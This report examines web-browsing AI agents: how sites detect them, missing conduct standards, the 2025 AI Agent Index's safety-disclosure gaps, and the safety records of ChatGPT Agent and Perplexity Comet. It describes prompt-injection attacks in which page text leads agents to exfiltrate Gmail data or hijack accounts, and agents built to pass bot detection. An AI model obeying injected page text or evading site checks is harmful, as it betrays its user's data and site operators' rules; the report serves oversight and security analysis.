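# AI agents on the web: missing standards of conduct and unpublished safety information

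## How AI agents use websites, and what a standard for them would cover

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. A large language model chooses the steps, and ordinary software executes them in a browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty agents, of which twenty-four were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. By October 2026, every major AI platform included a browser that an agent can operate, according to *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a paper from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards.

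Site operators, the people and companies who run websites, have long had two kinds of visitor. People visit through browsers, while crawlers, programs that fetch many pages for their owners, visit to build search indexes or, more recently, to collect training text for AI models. A web agent differs from both because it is software that acts for one particular person. An established standard is a rule that a recognised body has published after agreement and that most of those it addresses follow. As of October 2026, no such standard covers how an agent must identify itself to a site, which of the site's rules it must obey, or what its developer (the company that builds and offers it) must publish about the agent's safety.

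### From the instruction to the server

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest morning train to Paris on Friday. The agent's software passes the request to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model receives the current state of the page as a screenshot, the browser's internal tree of page elements, or both. It outputs a tool call, such as a click on the date field. The software executes the call, the page changes, and the software sends the new state back to the model.

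The railway's server receives none of this, only a series of web requests. The first comes from an IP address, the number that marks a connection's place on the network. It opens with a list of the encryption methods the visiting software supports, which varies between programs and so can help identify the software. The headers follow, including the User-Agent string, a line of text the software supplies to identify itself. The server returns the page and usually a cookie, a short text that the browser sends back with every later request so that the site can link the requests into one session. Scripts on the page can also report screen size, fonts and plugins. On the test site used for *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), they recorded clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movement to the millisecond.

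When the agent reaches the booking page, it logs in to the user's account, or the user logs in and hands the session back. After that, every request carries a cookie that identifies the customer, and payment adds a name and a card. The railway then has a full record of the sale, but the record may not show that software chose the train.

Each clue is weak on its own. The login identifies the account but not who is clicking. Anyone can fake a User-Agent string, but many agents don't need to. They run in a browser built on Chromium, the code base of Google Chrome, and send the same generic string as millions of people. Agents on a user's own computer also connect from an ordinary home IP address, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the address and string together cannot separate these agents from humans. A scraper, a program that copies content in bulk, can use the same browser and string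 and rotate through many addresses.

Operators who read only addresses and User-Agent strings often cannot tell people, agents and scrapers apart, but those who invest in detection sometimes can. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site, with 1,000 runs per agent. Browser features separated the agents poorly where several shared a browser, but differences in behaviour were clearer. Some agents pasted text where people type, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, detected one. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) also distinguished its agents from people, using a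 combination of network, header and browser data. Both studies used artificial sites and a handful of agents, and Wang and colleagues warn that later agents may behave more like humans.

Even if the railway could detect that software was using its site, it would still have the harder task of telling whether the software was buying a ticket for a traveller or buying up seats for a reseller. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes mechanisms for making this distinction, which would let sites admit agents acting for users and limit large-scale scripted abuse.

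### Whose request it is, and where the agent runs

Fayolle and colleagues divide AI traffic into three modes: crawlers collect pages for training, chatbots fetch pages live to answer a user's question, and agents browse and interact with pages with varying degrees of autonomy. The last two produce user-triggered requests, which are made because a particular user asked for something. If a traveller asks a chatbot whether Friday's trains are running and the chatbot opens the railway's notice page, that is one user-triggered request. An agent booking a ticket makes dozens, some of which change data in the railway's systems.

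Developers and network companies already label some of this traffic. OpenAI publishes the name and IP ranges of its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and lets sites exclude it through robots.txt, a file in which a site states which paths automated visitors should not fetch. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* sorts bots by who controls them. Operators control "direct" bots, while end users can control "intermediary" bots, such as ChatGPT Agent. But some crawlers combine search, agent use and training, so a site cannot tell which purpose a given request serves. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that these mixed crawlers made up over 36% of the crawler activity that Cloudflare could sort by purpose in 2026.

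Where an agent runs also affects how a site can block it. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, run on the user's own machine. Their requests come from the user's IP address and can use logins already held in the browser. If the railway blocks that address, it blocks the customer too. ChatGPT Agent runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, so its requests come from OpenAI's systems and a site can recognise or refuse them as a group.

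Even then the User-Agent string may not help. In August 2025 Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on software, inspected what ChatGPT Agent sent to a site. The string named Chrome, although he was using Firefox. A separate header pointed to chatgpt.com and came with a cryptographic signature that a site can check against a published key. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same kind of signed request for its current cloud browser. Few developers offer sites any such means of checking. Only seven of the thirty agents in the Index have published, stable User-Agent strings and address ranges.

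### How much the user decides

Two agents that send identical requests can leave their users with very different amounts of control. The most common scale for this comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. The five levels are named after the user's role, and the train booking can run at any of them.

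1. Operator. The user plans and drives the booking. The agent may suggest a search or summarise the fares, but it takes no action until the user calls for it.
2. Collaborator. User and agent share the planning and the work. The agent might compare timetables while the user picks a seat, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences, such as whether a change of trains is acceptable. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
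4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it cannot go on alone: for a password, after a failure, or for consent to a consequential step such as payment.
5. Observer. The agent books the ticket by itself. The user can read a log and press an emergency stop, and has no other influence.

Regulators have based rules on scales like this before. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate agents inside companies and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as the precedent. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents, whose main interface is a web browser, mostly at levels 4 and 5.

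Approval at level 4 protects users only as far as they pay attention, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open problems. The scale is also incomplete for site operators, because it describes the agent's relation to the user but not to the site. At level 2, a person and an agent may take turns within one session, under one cookie, so labeling the whole session "agent" would be wrong for part of it. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate, issued by an outside body, that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. They intend it for developers and other agents, though a website could in principle read it too.

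### Traffic in 2026

Le Hegaret's paper, finalised on 20 October 2026, collects the main traffic figures. It opens with the caveat that they come from companies' own networks, each measures a different part of the traffic, and they are not directly comparable.

| Source of the figure | Share of traffic | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2026 | more than half | everything that no human interaction with the site started, AI or not |
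| Ruishu Information (China), early 2025 to mid-2026 | about 68% bots; AI agents rising from under 1% to 8–12% | logs of its own protection network |
| DataDome, June 2026 | 1.7% | all AI requests on its network |

The share Ruishu reports for agents alone is several times the share DataDome reports for all AI. Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions. DataDome counted 17.7 billion "AI agent" requests in the second quarter of 2026, but its list of agents includes Meta-WebIndexer, which this report counts as a crawler. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" became the majority for the first time this year, but the figure covers all bots. Wang and colleagues cite another count in which bots had already reached 51% in 2024.

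Estimates of growth vary as widely. Le Hegaret cites a Cloudflare figure that daily agent requests rose by more than 1,700%, or about eighteenfold, in the year to September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes growth of 7,851%, or about eightyfold, from the security company HUMAN Security for agents that click links and fill in forms. Cloudflare and HUMAN Security also sell tools for managing this traffic. Agent use seems to be growing fast from a small base, but there is no single figure for its size.

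HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) is the most detailed source on which agents visit websites. It gives monthly counts from the sites that the company protects. In June 2026, Comet produced 47.6% of agent traffic, Claude 20.8%, OpenAI's browser Atlas 16.5% and ChatGPT Agent 7.0%. The ranking is unstable. OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August, and in that month's count ChatGPT Agent had 19.8% and Comet 40.7%. The counts omit any agent that the company fails to recognise, so the shares partly reflect how easy each product is to spot.

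Product and search pages drew 79% of the June traffic, while checkout and payment pages drew 2.34%. The August figure for checkout was 2.1%. HUMAN Security concludes that people use agents mainly for research. That is plausible, but the figures count pages rather than tasks, and an agent that opens forty listings and then buys one ticket would produce much the same split. Site operators blocked 8.9% of agent traffic on these sites in May and 21% in June.

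### How a technical standard comes about

The two bodies that matter most for the web are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which looks after its underlying protocols, and W3C. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, but this is a working document that expires after six months, not a standard. If a working group adopts the draft, its members revise it in public until the chairs judge that they have rough consensus. After further review it becomes a numbered Request for Comments (RFC), though some RFCs only inform or record an experiment. W3C has a similar process, in which a working group's draft goes through public review and needs evidence of working implementations before W3C publishes it as a Recommendation. W3C also has community groups, which need only five supporters to launch and may publish their own specifications, according to its *Proposed Group* notice for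 an Agent-to-Web Framework. A document with W3C's name on it can therefore be anything from a few people's proposal to an agreed standard.

Neither body can compel anyone to comply with a standard it publishes. Developers adopt most internet standards out of self-interest. For example, a browser that breaks the rules for requesting pages cannot load pages. Rules of conduct lack that incentive, because an agent that ignores robots.txt still gets the page, and often gets more of it than an agent that complies. Wang and colleagues therefore call robots.txt and the newer schemes for signing requests "fundamentally voluntary". A conduct standard gains force when something outside it attaches consequences to violations, for instance when large sites refuse visitors that do not comply, or when a contract, a court or a statute refers to the text.

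### Five things a standard could govern

*AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) separates a policy layer, where a site states its rules, from an identity layer and an enforcement layer. These layers help a site decide which agents to admit, but they leave out the user, the public, and what happens after an agent is admitted. A fuller list of what a standard would cover has five parts.

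1. Identification: whether an agent must tell the railway that it is an agent and which developer stands behind it, and how the railway can verify this. Signed requests address this part.
2. Permission to enter: which pages the agent may open, who decides, and whether a customer's consent can override the site's refusal. Robots.txt covers some of this ground, but its authors wrote it for crawlers.
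3. Behaviour on the site: how fast the agent may send requests, whether it may solve tests meant to keep bots out, and which steps need a human. The W3C notice for the Agent-to-Web Framework states that existing technologies for crawling and content use do not cover agents' actions.
4. Duties to the user: whether the agent must seek consent before it pays, what it may do with the login and the card, and whose interests it serves when the railway's page promotes a dearer ticket. Le Hegaret counts agents, like browsers, as user agents in W3C's sense, software that acts for a person on the web.
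5. Published safety information: what the developer must disclose about tests, safeguards and known failures, for instance with prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text on a page as an instruction.

An agent can meet one part of such a standard and fail another. A valid signature shows the railway that a request came from OpenAI's browser, but it doesn't establish that the railway permits such requests or that the traveller agreed to the fare. Identification and permission need a format that two machines can exchange in milliseconds, so they suit the IETF and W3C. Safety information needs no protocol, but a developer must be willing or obliged to publish it. In the Index, 135 of the 240 entries for this information were empty.

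## The 2025 AI Agent Index: what thirty agents publish about safety

Staufer and colleagues counted the 135 empty entries in the 2025 AI Agent Index, their database of what the developers of thirty agents had made public by 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents. The index therefore shows what a customer, site operator or regulator could have learned about each product from its documentation, its website and a look at its interface. How much readers can conclude from the counts depends on how the researchers chose the agents and filled in the entries.

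### How the researchers chose the agents

The researchers first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in its research mode, to list the most significant agents on the market, and ended up with 95 candidates. Two experts on the Chinese industry helped find gaps. The researchers also compared their list with the previous edition of the Index, Princeton's leaderboard of agents and an online directory of more than 600 products.

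A candidate had to count as an agent in the first place. It needed to work with limited supervision, at level 2 or above on the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, and to pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change something and not only report, and enough flexibility to handle loosely worded tasks. It then had to show that it mattered, in any one of three ways:

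- public interest, meaning at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub;
- a developer worth at least $1 billion;
- a developer of recognised standing, meaning one that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), has signed one of two sets of safety commitments, or appears in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on disclosure.

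Finally, the product had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks. The last condition excluded tools that only write code or only analyse legal documents.

These thresholds favour well-funded companies, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer that has signed safety commitments qualifies more easily than an unknown start-up. The largest AI companies also published the most about safety, so the thirty agents may give too favourable a picture of the whole market.

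Twelve of the thirty agents are chat applications with agentic tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for their own workflows. The grouping follows each product's main interface, so it does not separate web agents from the rest. ChatGPT Agent operates a browser but counts as a chat application. The AI Agent Index's website lists Browser Use as an enterprise platform, although the paper discusses it as a browser agent and its developer advertises that it browses "like a human". The browser group also includes two products, from Alibaba and ByteDance, that operate phones or desktop computers. Because there are only five browser agents, a change in one can shift the group's percentages considerably.

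### How they filled in the entries

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Four fields hold the figures used to decide which agents to include, such as search volume. The other 41 cover the product, the company, the technology, the user's control, the agent's interactions with other systems and people, and safety.

Seven of the paper's authors each took charge of particular fields across all thirty agents, so that one person judged every entry on sandboxing, for example, by the same standard. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and opened accounts where they could. They ran no experiments, and their instructions specifically excluded testing how an agent identifies itself to websites. A second annotator then reviewed every entry. The annotators disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries, under 3%, and settled these by discussion.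 This low rate is weaker evidence of reliability than if both had filled in the entries independently, because someone reviewing a finished entry is more likely to agree with it. The team also used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for errors, and checked its suggestions by hand.

"None found" means the annotators found no public information, "None" means they confirmed an absence, and "Not applicable" means the field made no sense for the product. In the safety fields, a developer that tested its agent but kept the results private gets the same "None found" as one that never ran a test.

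On 12 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues sent every company its draft entries and asked for comments by 11 January 2026. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% had responded by publication, and only four of thirty had given substantive comments. Most entries therefore lack a check by the developers, who are best placed to know what they have published. The previous edition had a higher response rate, which the researchers attribute to its larger share of academic projects.

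### What the safety fields contained

| Safety field | What the annotators looked for | Result across the thirty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | measures against harmful actions | 9 with none documented |
| Sandboxing | whether the agent runs in an isolated environment | 9 with isolation documented |
| Risk evaluation | which kinds of risk the developer assessed | 7 with system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
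| Internal safety evaluations | the developer's own tests and their results | 25 with no results |
| Third-party testing | outside tests of the agent itself | 23 with no information |
| Benchmarks | scores on standard tests, as the developer reports them | 9 with capability scores |
| Bug bounty | a programme for reporting flaws | 18 with a programme |
| Known incidents | incidents and vulnerabilities in 2025 | 8 with at least one |

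Across eight fields for thirty agents, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 69 of 104 (66%), followed by browser agents at 24 of 40 (60%) and chat applications at 42 of 96 (44%). Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and Kimi OK Computer, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each had information in only one.

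Developers were much more forthcoming about topics other than safety. The revised paper counts 227 empty fields in the whole Index. If both totals use the same counting rule, 92 of the 1,110 entries outside the safety category are empty, or about 8%. Prices, advertised uses and technical features are easy to find because they help sell the product.

Developers publish the least about test results, which would show whether the guardrails and bug bounties they describe work. Of the 60 entries for internal evaluations and third-party testing, 48 (80%) were empty. Staufer and colleagues could document outside testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The developers of half the thirty agents refer to a general safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company handles risks from its models. Staufer and colleagues see this as a weak form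 of "safety washing", in which developers publish broad principles but not the evidence needed to judge them.

Chinese developers published less than American ones. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework. Two native speakers reviewed this part of the Index, including documents available only in Mandarin. The Index notes that the companies may still follow rules they have not published.

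### How many agents have a system card of their own

A system card is a developer's published report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a system. Most cover a model, which can power many products. Staufer and colleagues looked for cards about the whole agent, including its tools, memory and permissions, because much of an agent's safety depends on them. A model's card may report how often the model obeys a malicious instruction in a test, but it can't show whether booking software built around that model asks a traveller for approval before paying.

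"The 2025 AI Agent Index" lists four systems with an agent-specific card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the Index's website, only these four of the thirteen agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

Four is probably a generous count of the agents with a dedicated system card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not named among the thirty agents; Google's entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. The AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code refers to the system card of Opus 4.5, a model, in four of the eight safety fields: risks assessed, internal evaluations, outside testing and benchmarks. The paper is also inconsistent, because its case study of ChatGPT Agent mentions only two systems with a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A strict reader could accept only two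 of the four. Either way, at least 26 of the thirty agents had no such document at the end of 2025.

Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This concentration lets evaluators focus on a few models, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, but it also means that a safety regression in one model can reach many products at once. They argue that documenting only the model can give buyers and regulators false assurance, because an agent's risks depend on its tools and autonomy. In HubSpot's Breeze, an enterprise platform, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the software that directs them, and the customer decides which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a database changes can run without it. OpenAI's model tests don't cover the customer's decision about approval.

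The eight fields also omit some information that bears on safety. The Index records approval rules, activity logs and stop buttons in a separate category, user control, where the documentation was fuller. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and ten gave a detailed trace of what the agent was doing. Four agents that can act on their own had no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. According to the Index, four products asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying.

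### What developers publish about conduct on the web

The Index records separately how agents deal with sites and with people other than their users. For 21 of the thirty agents, the annotators found no documented default on whether the agent tells people that it is an AI. This gap would matter if, for example, a booking agent wrote to the railway's customer service about a refund. Enterprise platforms generally leave such disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. Only three products support watermarks that identify generated media as AI-made.

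Technical identification identifies an agent to a site's servers, not to the people behind them. A site can look up only the seven agents that publish stable User-Agent strings and address ranges. Another six use strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests at the end of 2025. More than half of the thirty agents have neither a published identity nor a documented resemblance to an ordinary browser.

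The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of 20 February 2026, describes the code and addresses of the six agents that look like Chrome as "designed to mimic human browsing behaviour" and to get past measures against bots. That is a fair description of Browser Use, which is marketed on its ability to do so. But an agent that runs inside the user's own browser will resemble that browser whatever its developer intends. The entries show that sites have trouble recognising such agents, but not that every developer wanted this.

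The same release quotes Staufer saying that operators "can no longer distinguish" between a person, a legitimate agent and a scraper. This claim goes beyond the Index's evidence, which includes no observations of traffic. Wang and colleagues' classifier also did distinguish agents from people.

Sixteen agents had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out) or how the agent gets access to pages. Many of these were enterprise platforms that reach the web through another company's search service or scraper, so the developer may never have written a policy. The developers of six agents promise that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but this doesn't necessarily cover an agent that opens a page for a user.

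A developer's promises may also differ from how its agent behaves. The Claude Code entry includes Anthropic's commitment to follow robots.txt and not to bypass CAPTCHAs. It also includes reports from site operators of very heavy crawling and, in some cases, of apparent disregard for their preferences until new rules took effect. The Index was right to record both, but a table that only marks the field as filled hides the conflict. A study could settle such conflicts by sending agents to a test site and logging their requests.

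### Which figures are current

The press release and an early text of the paper give one set of numbers. A revised text on the Index's website, in the format of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, gives another. Staufer and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper in that conference's proceedings on 25 June 2026.

| | Press release and early text | Revised text |
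|---|---|---|
| Empty fields, whole Index | 198 of 1,350 | 227 of 1,350 |
| Empty safety fields | 133 of 240 | 135 of 240 |
| Enterprise platforms | 67 of 104 (64%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 25 of 40 (63%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 41 of 96 (43%) | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents with known incidents | 5 | 8 |

The safety fields changed little between the two versions, but the early text mislabelled the enterprise platforms' figure of 67 missing entries out of 104 as belonging to "browser agents". The press release repeated the mistake and wrongly reported that browser agents had the highest rate of missing safety information, at 64%. With eight fields per agent, the five browser agents have only 40 entries, while the thirteen enterprise platforms have 104. The enterprise platforms had the highest rate in both versions.

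The net change in the safety category was only two, so most of the rise from 198 to 227 must come from other categories. One possible cause is a change in what counted as empty. The chart behind the revised total shades "None" and "None found" alike, although the method treats a confirmed absence as information.

The revised list of incidents adds Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow's agents. Claude Code should have been on the original list, since the sample entry in the paper's appendix already mentioned a cyber-espionage campaign that used it. The revision also weakens a claim still in the paper, that incidents "concentrate in browser agents". Of the eight agents with incidents, two are browser agents, three are chat applications and three are enterprise platforms. Browser agents have the highest rate, at two in five, but this is weak evidence because there are so few products.

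The corrected figures still describe products as they were on 31 December 2025. At least one of the five browser agents, ChatGPT Atlas, has since shut down.

### What an empty field can and cannot show

An empty field means that specialists searched thoroughly and found nothing, but the developer may still have done safety work. Staufer and colleagues list missed internal evaluations among their limitations. The gap between what developers did and what the search found may be widest for enterprise platforms, whose developers present safety mainly as compliance and data security. Twenty-five of the thirty agents have some documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. The Index lists these standards under the company, so they don't count toward the eight safety fields. That is defensible, because a data-security audit doesn't show whether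 an agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. But part of the enterprise group's poor result reflects the choice of fields.

The difference between an unpublished test and no test matters less to a site operator or a customer than to the developer, because neither gives an outsider anything to check. The count is therefore a valid measure of disclosure. It doesn't show how safe the agents are, and "The 2025 AI Agent Index" doesn't claim that it does.

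Two of the eight fields, benchmark results and known incidents, fit poorly even in a measure of disclosure. Nine agents have benchmark results, but these mostly measure how well the agents write code or operate a computer, not how safe they are. The known incidents field is empty unless someone has reported an attack on the agent or a flaw in it. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry has information in four of the eight fields, including known incidents, which lists criticism of a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer and a prompt-injection flaw that the browser company Brave found. Comet's count of four therefore includes work done by outsiders, not by its developer, Perplexity.

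More than half of the entries are empty with or without these two fields. Nine of the thirty agents reported benchmarks and eight had incidents, so the two fields contain at most 43 of the 135 empty entries. At least 92 of the remaining 180 entries, or 51%, are therefore empty.

Comparisons between individual agents are much less robust. The release calls Comet one of the least transparent agents in the Index, yet Comet has four empty fields, slightly fewer than the browser group's average of 4.8. Claude Code has no empty fields, but four of its eight rely on the card for Opus 4.5. The annotators' instructions exclude evaluations of a model alone unless the context ties them to the agent. The annotators had a reasonable case for including the card, because it has a section on agentic misuse and results from an outside benchmark for attacks on tool use. If they had excluded it, Claude Code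 would have had four filled fields, the same number as Comet, though few readers of both sets of documents would call them equally informative.

The count treats a field as filled whether it holds a line of text or a long evaluation. In the paper's account of Breeze, HubSpot names the firm that carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, but gives neither method nor results. The annotators noted that weakness in the full entry, but the count doesn't reflect it. Across the Index, non-empty entries average fourteen words.

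A better scale would have at least three steps: no information, a claim without evidence, and a test whose method and results others can examine. The annotators could apply it to the sources they have already archived. Developers could, with little effort, state which version of the agent they tested, which tools were switched on, and whether a result applies to the agent or to the model inside it. It would also be useful for them to say when no outside test has taken place, since the index could then record "None" instead of "None found".

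### Why the 2024 edition gives no trend

The Index's predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), is known as the 2024 AI Agent Index although it appeared in February 2025. It documented 67 systems and found that developers supplied ample information about what their systems could do but little about safety and risk management. About 70% of the systems had some public documentation and 49.3% had public code, but only 19.4% had a published safety policy, and developers reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%.

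The newer edition's figures suggest progress since the earlier one, but they may not mean that disclosure roughly doubled within a year. There are references to a safety framework for half of the thirty agents in the newer edition, while roughly a fifth of those in the earlier edition had a safety policy. Outside testing is documented for three of the thirty, and up to seven have at least some information about it, compared with at most six of 67 in the earlier edition.

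The two editions' figures are not comparable because they cover different kinds of product. The 2024 edition had broader criteria and included agents from academic groups, which seldom have a corporate safety policy. The 2025 edition required evidence of public interest or a substantial developer, and having signed safety commitments counted as such evidence. This selection would likely have raised the share with safety frameworks even if no company had changed its practices.

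The 2025 edition also changed the questions. Of its 41 descriptive fields, 16 are new, 16 are modified, split or merged versions of older ones, and only nine are unaltered. The team deleted eight others. A "formal safety policy" for a system differs from a developer's company-wide framework, which is easier to find for a large company with many products. Staufer and colleagues describe their edition as a revision of the first, not a repetition. Their common finding from the two editions is only that both show shortcomings in what developers disclose about safety.

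The 2025 AI Agent Index is also meant as a baseline for later measurement. That would require a second round that applies the same eight fields and the same definition of an empty entry to whichever of the thirty products still exist. New agents would have to be counted separately, so that a change in the list is not mistaken for a change in what developers publish.

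## ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity Comet: a detailed safety record and a thin one

ChatGPT Agent and Comet do much the same work. OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent on the day of its launch, 17 July 2025, with results from tests of the agent itself. The Index found no such card for Comet. Most of the public record on Comet's safety comes from outside researchers who found flaws in the browser, and from Perplexity's papers on one of its defences.

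### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product with a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running code and connectors to sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more damage in this product than in its earlier ones, because the agent has more tools at once. For comparison, the card includes results for Operator, OpenAI's previous browser agent, in versions built on GPT-4o and o3.

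| Share of attacks the agent resisted | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted data theft, text browser, synthetic pages | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

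In the hardest cases, a page tried to make the agent look up private data and send it to an attacker. The agent failed a third of these, and the older Operator with o3 did better on both tests of data theft. OpenAI based its visual-browser tests on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so failures on ordinary pages should be much rarer. The figures also cover only the model's behaviour, not OpenAI's other safeguards. The company had added monitors to detect injections, limited what the terminal could download, and switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker could not extract data from it.

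OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to ask the user before any action that affects the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests, it asked 91.0% of the times it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the evaluation wrongly counted many confirmations as failures. Among critical actions, the agent asked before every financial transaction and permission change, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also wanted it to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. It refused 89% of them, compared with 98% for Operator with o3.

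OpenAI added "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, such as an email or bank account where the user has logged in. For the rest of the task, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. The card has no results for this feature. Watch Mode can check that the user is present, but the agent probably wouldn't pause if the user kept the window open while reading something else on the screen.

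The card gives more detail about outside testing for biological risk than for prompt injection. On biological risk, FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI patched all of them. On prompt injection, the card mentions only "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing", without names, hours or the number of successful attacks. OpenAI says it withheld attack details and updates to its defences to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. That is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but the testers' names and hours wouldn't help an attacker, and OpenAI published both for FAR.AI's work on biological risk.

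The card also omits the size of the prompt-injection test sets, how many attempts each attacker had, and how often an attack got past all the defences together. A reader therefore can't work out how likely the whole product was to leak data. Site operators learn even less, because the card contains no policy on robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry found no statement on web conduct specific to the agent. Still, the card gives users some idea of where the agent is weak, and OpenAI published several results on which its new product did worse than its old one.

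### Comet's record at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, four of the eight safety fields in Comet's Index entry were empty, and the Index listed no outside test of the browser, though Perplexity had hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack Comet before its launch. That audit was under way in April 2025, but its results became public only in February 2026, too late for the Index and for anyone who chose a browser in 2025.

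Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) starts by mapping where user data sits. The user's computer holds cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers run the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carry data between the two. The testers wrote pages with deceptive text, such as false security checks and messages that appeared to come from the user. When a user asked Comet to summarise such a page, the testers could make it send the contents of the user's Gmail account to their server. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the post that the company closed these gaps before launch. The audit gives no success rates, so it shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would have worked.

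Closing those gaps did not remove the wider problem. On 25 July 2025, a researcher at Brave reported a similar flaw to Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. An attacker could hide an instruction in a forum comment and take over the Perplexity account of a user who asked for a summary of the page. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A second test in August suggested that the flaw was gone. Brave published its report on 20 August, then added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully fixed the flaw.

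Other reports followed in October. Brave described instructions hidden in images as text too faint for people to notice but readable by the software. Willison remarked that Brave's post left it unclear whether the companies concerned had fixed the problem. LayerX, a browser security company, found that a single crafted link could give an attacker access to data in applications connected to Comet, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025). PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* recounts that LayerX reported its findings to Perplexity in August and that Perplexity marked them "not applicable". By contrast, Perplexity reassessed a flaw reported by another security company, ActiveFence, after disclosure and rated it more serious, according to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing*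 (2025).

These reports are weak evidence that Comet was less safe than its competitors. Brave is building a rival assistant, and LayerX and ActiveFence sell security products, so all three gain from publicity about such flaws. Researchers also look hardest at prominent products, and Brave's second report covered other AI browsers too. Perplexity's responses are more informative. Its fix for one flaw was incomplete twice, it initially rejected one set of reports, and it rated another flaw too low. Users learned this from researchers who chose which flaws to look for and when to publish, whereas a report from Perplexity could have covered the whole product.

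### BrowseSafe and what its scores measure

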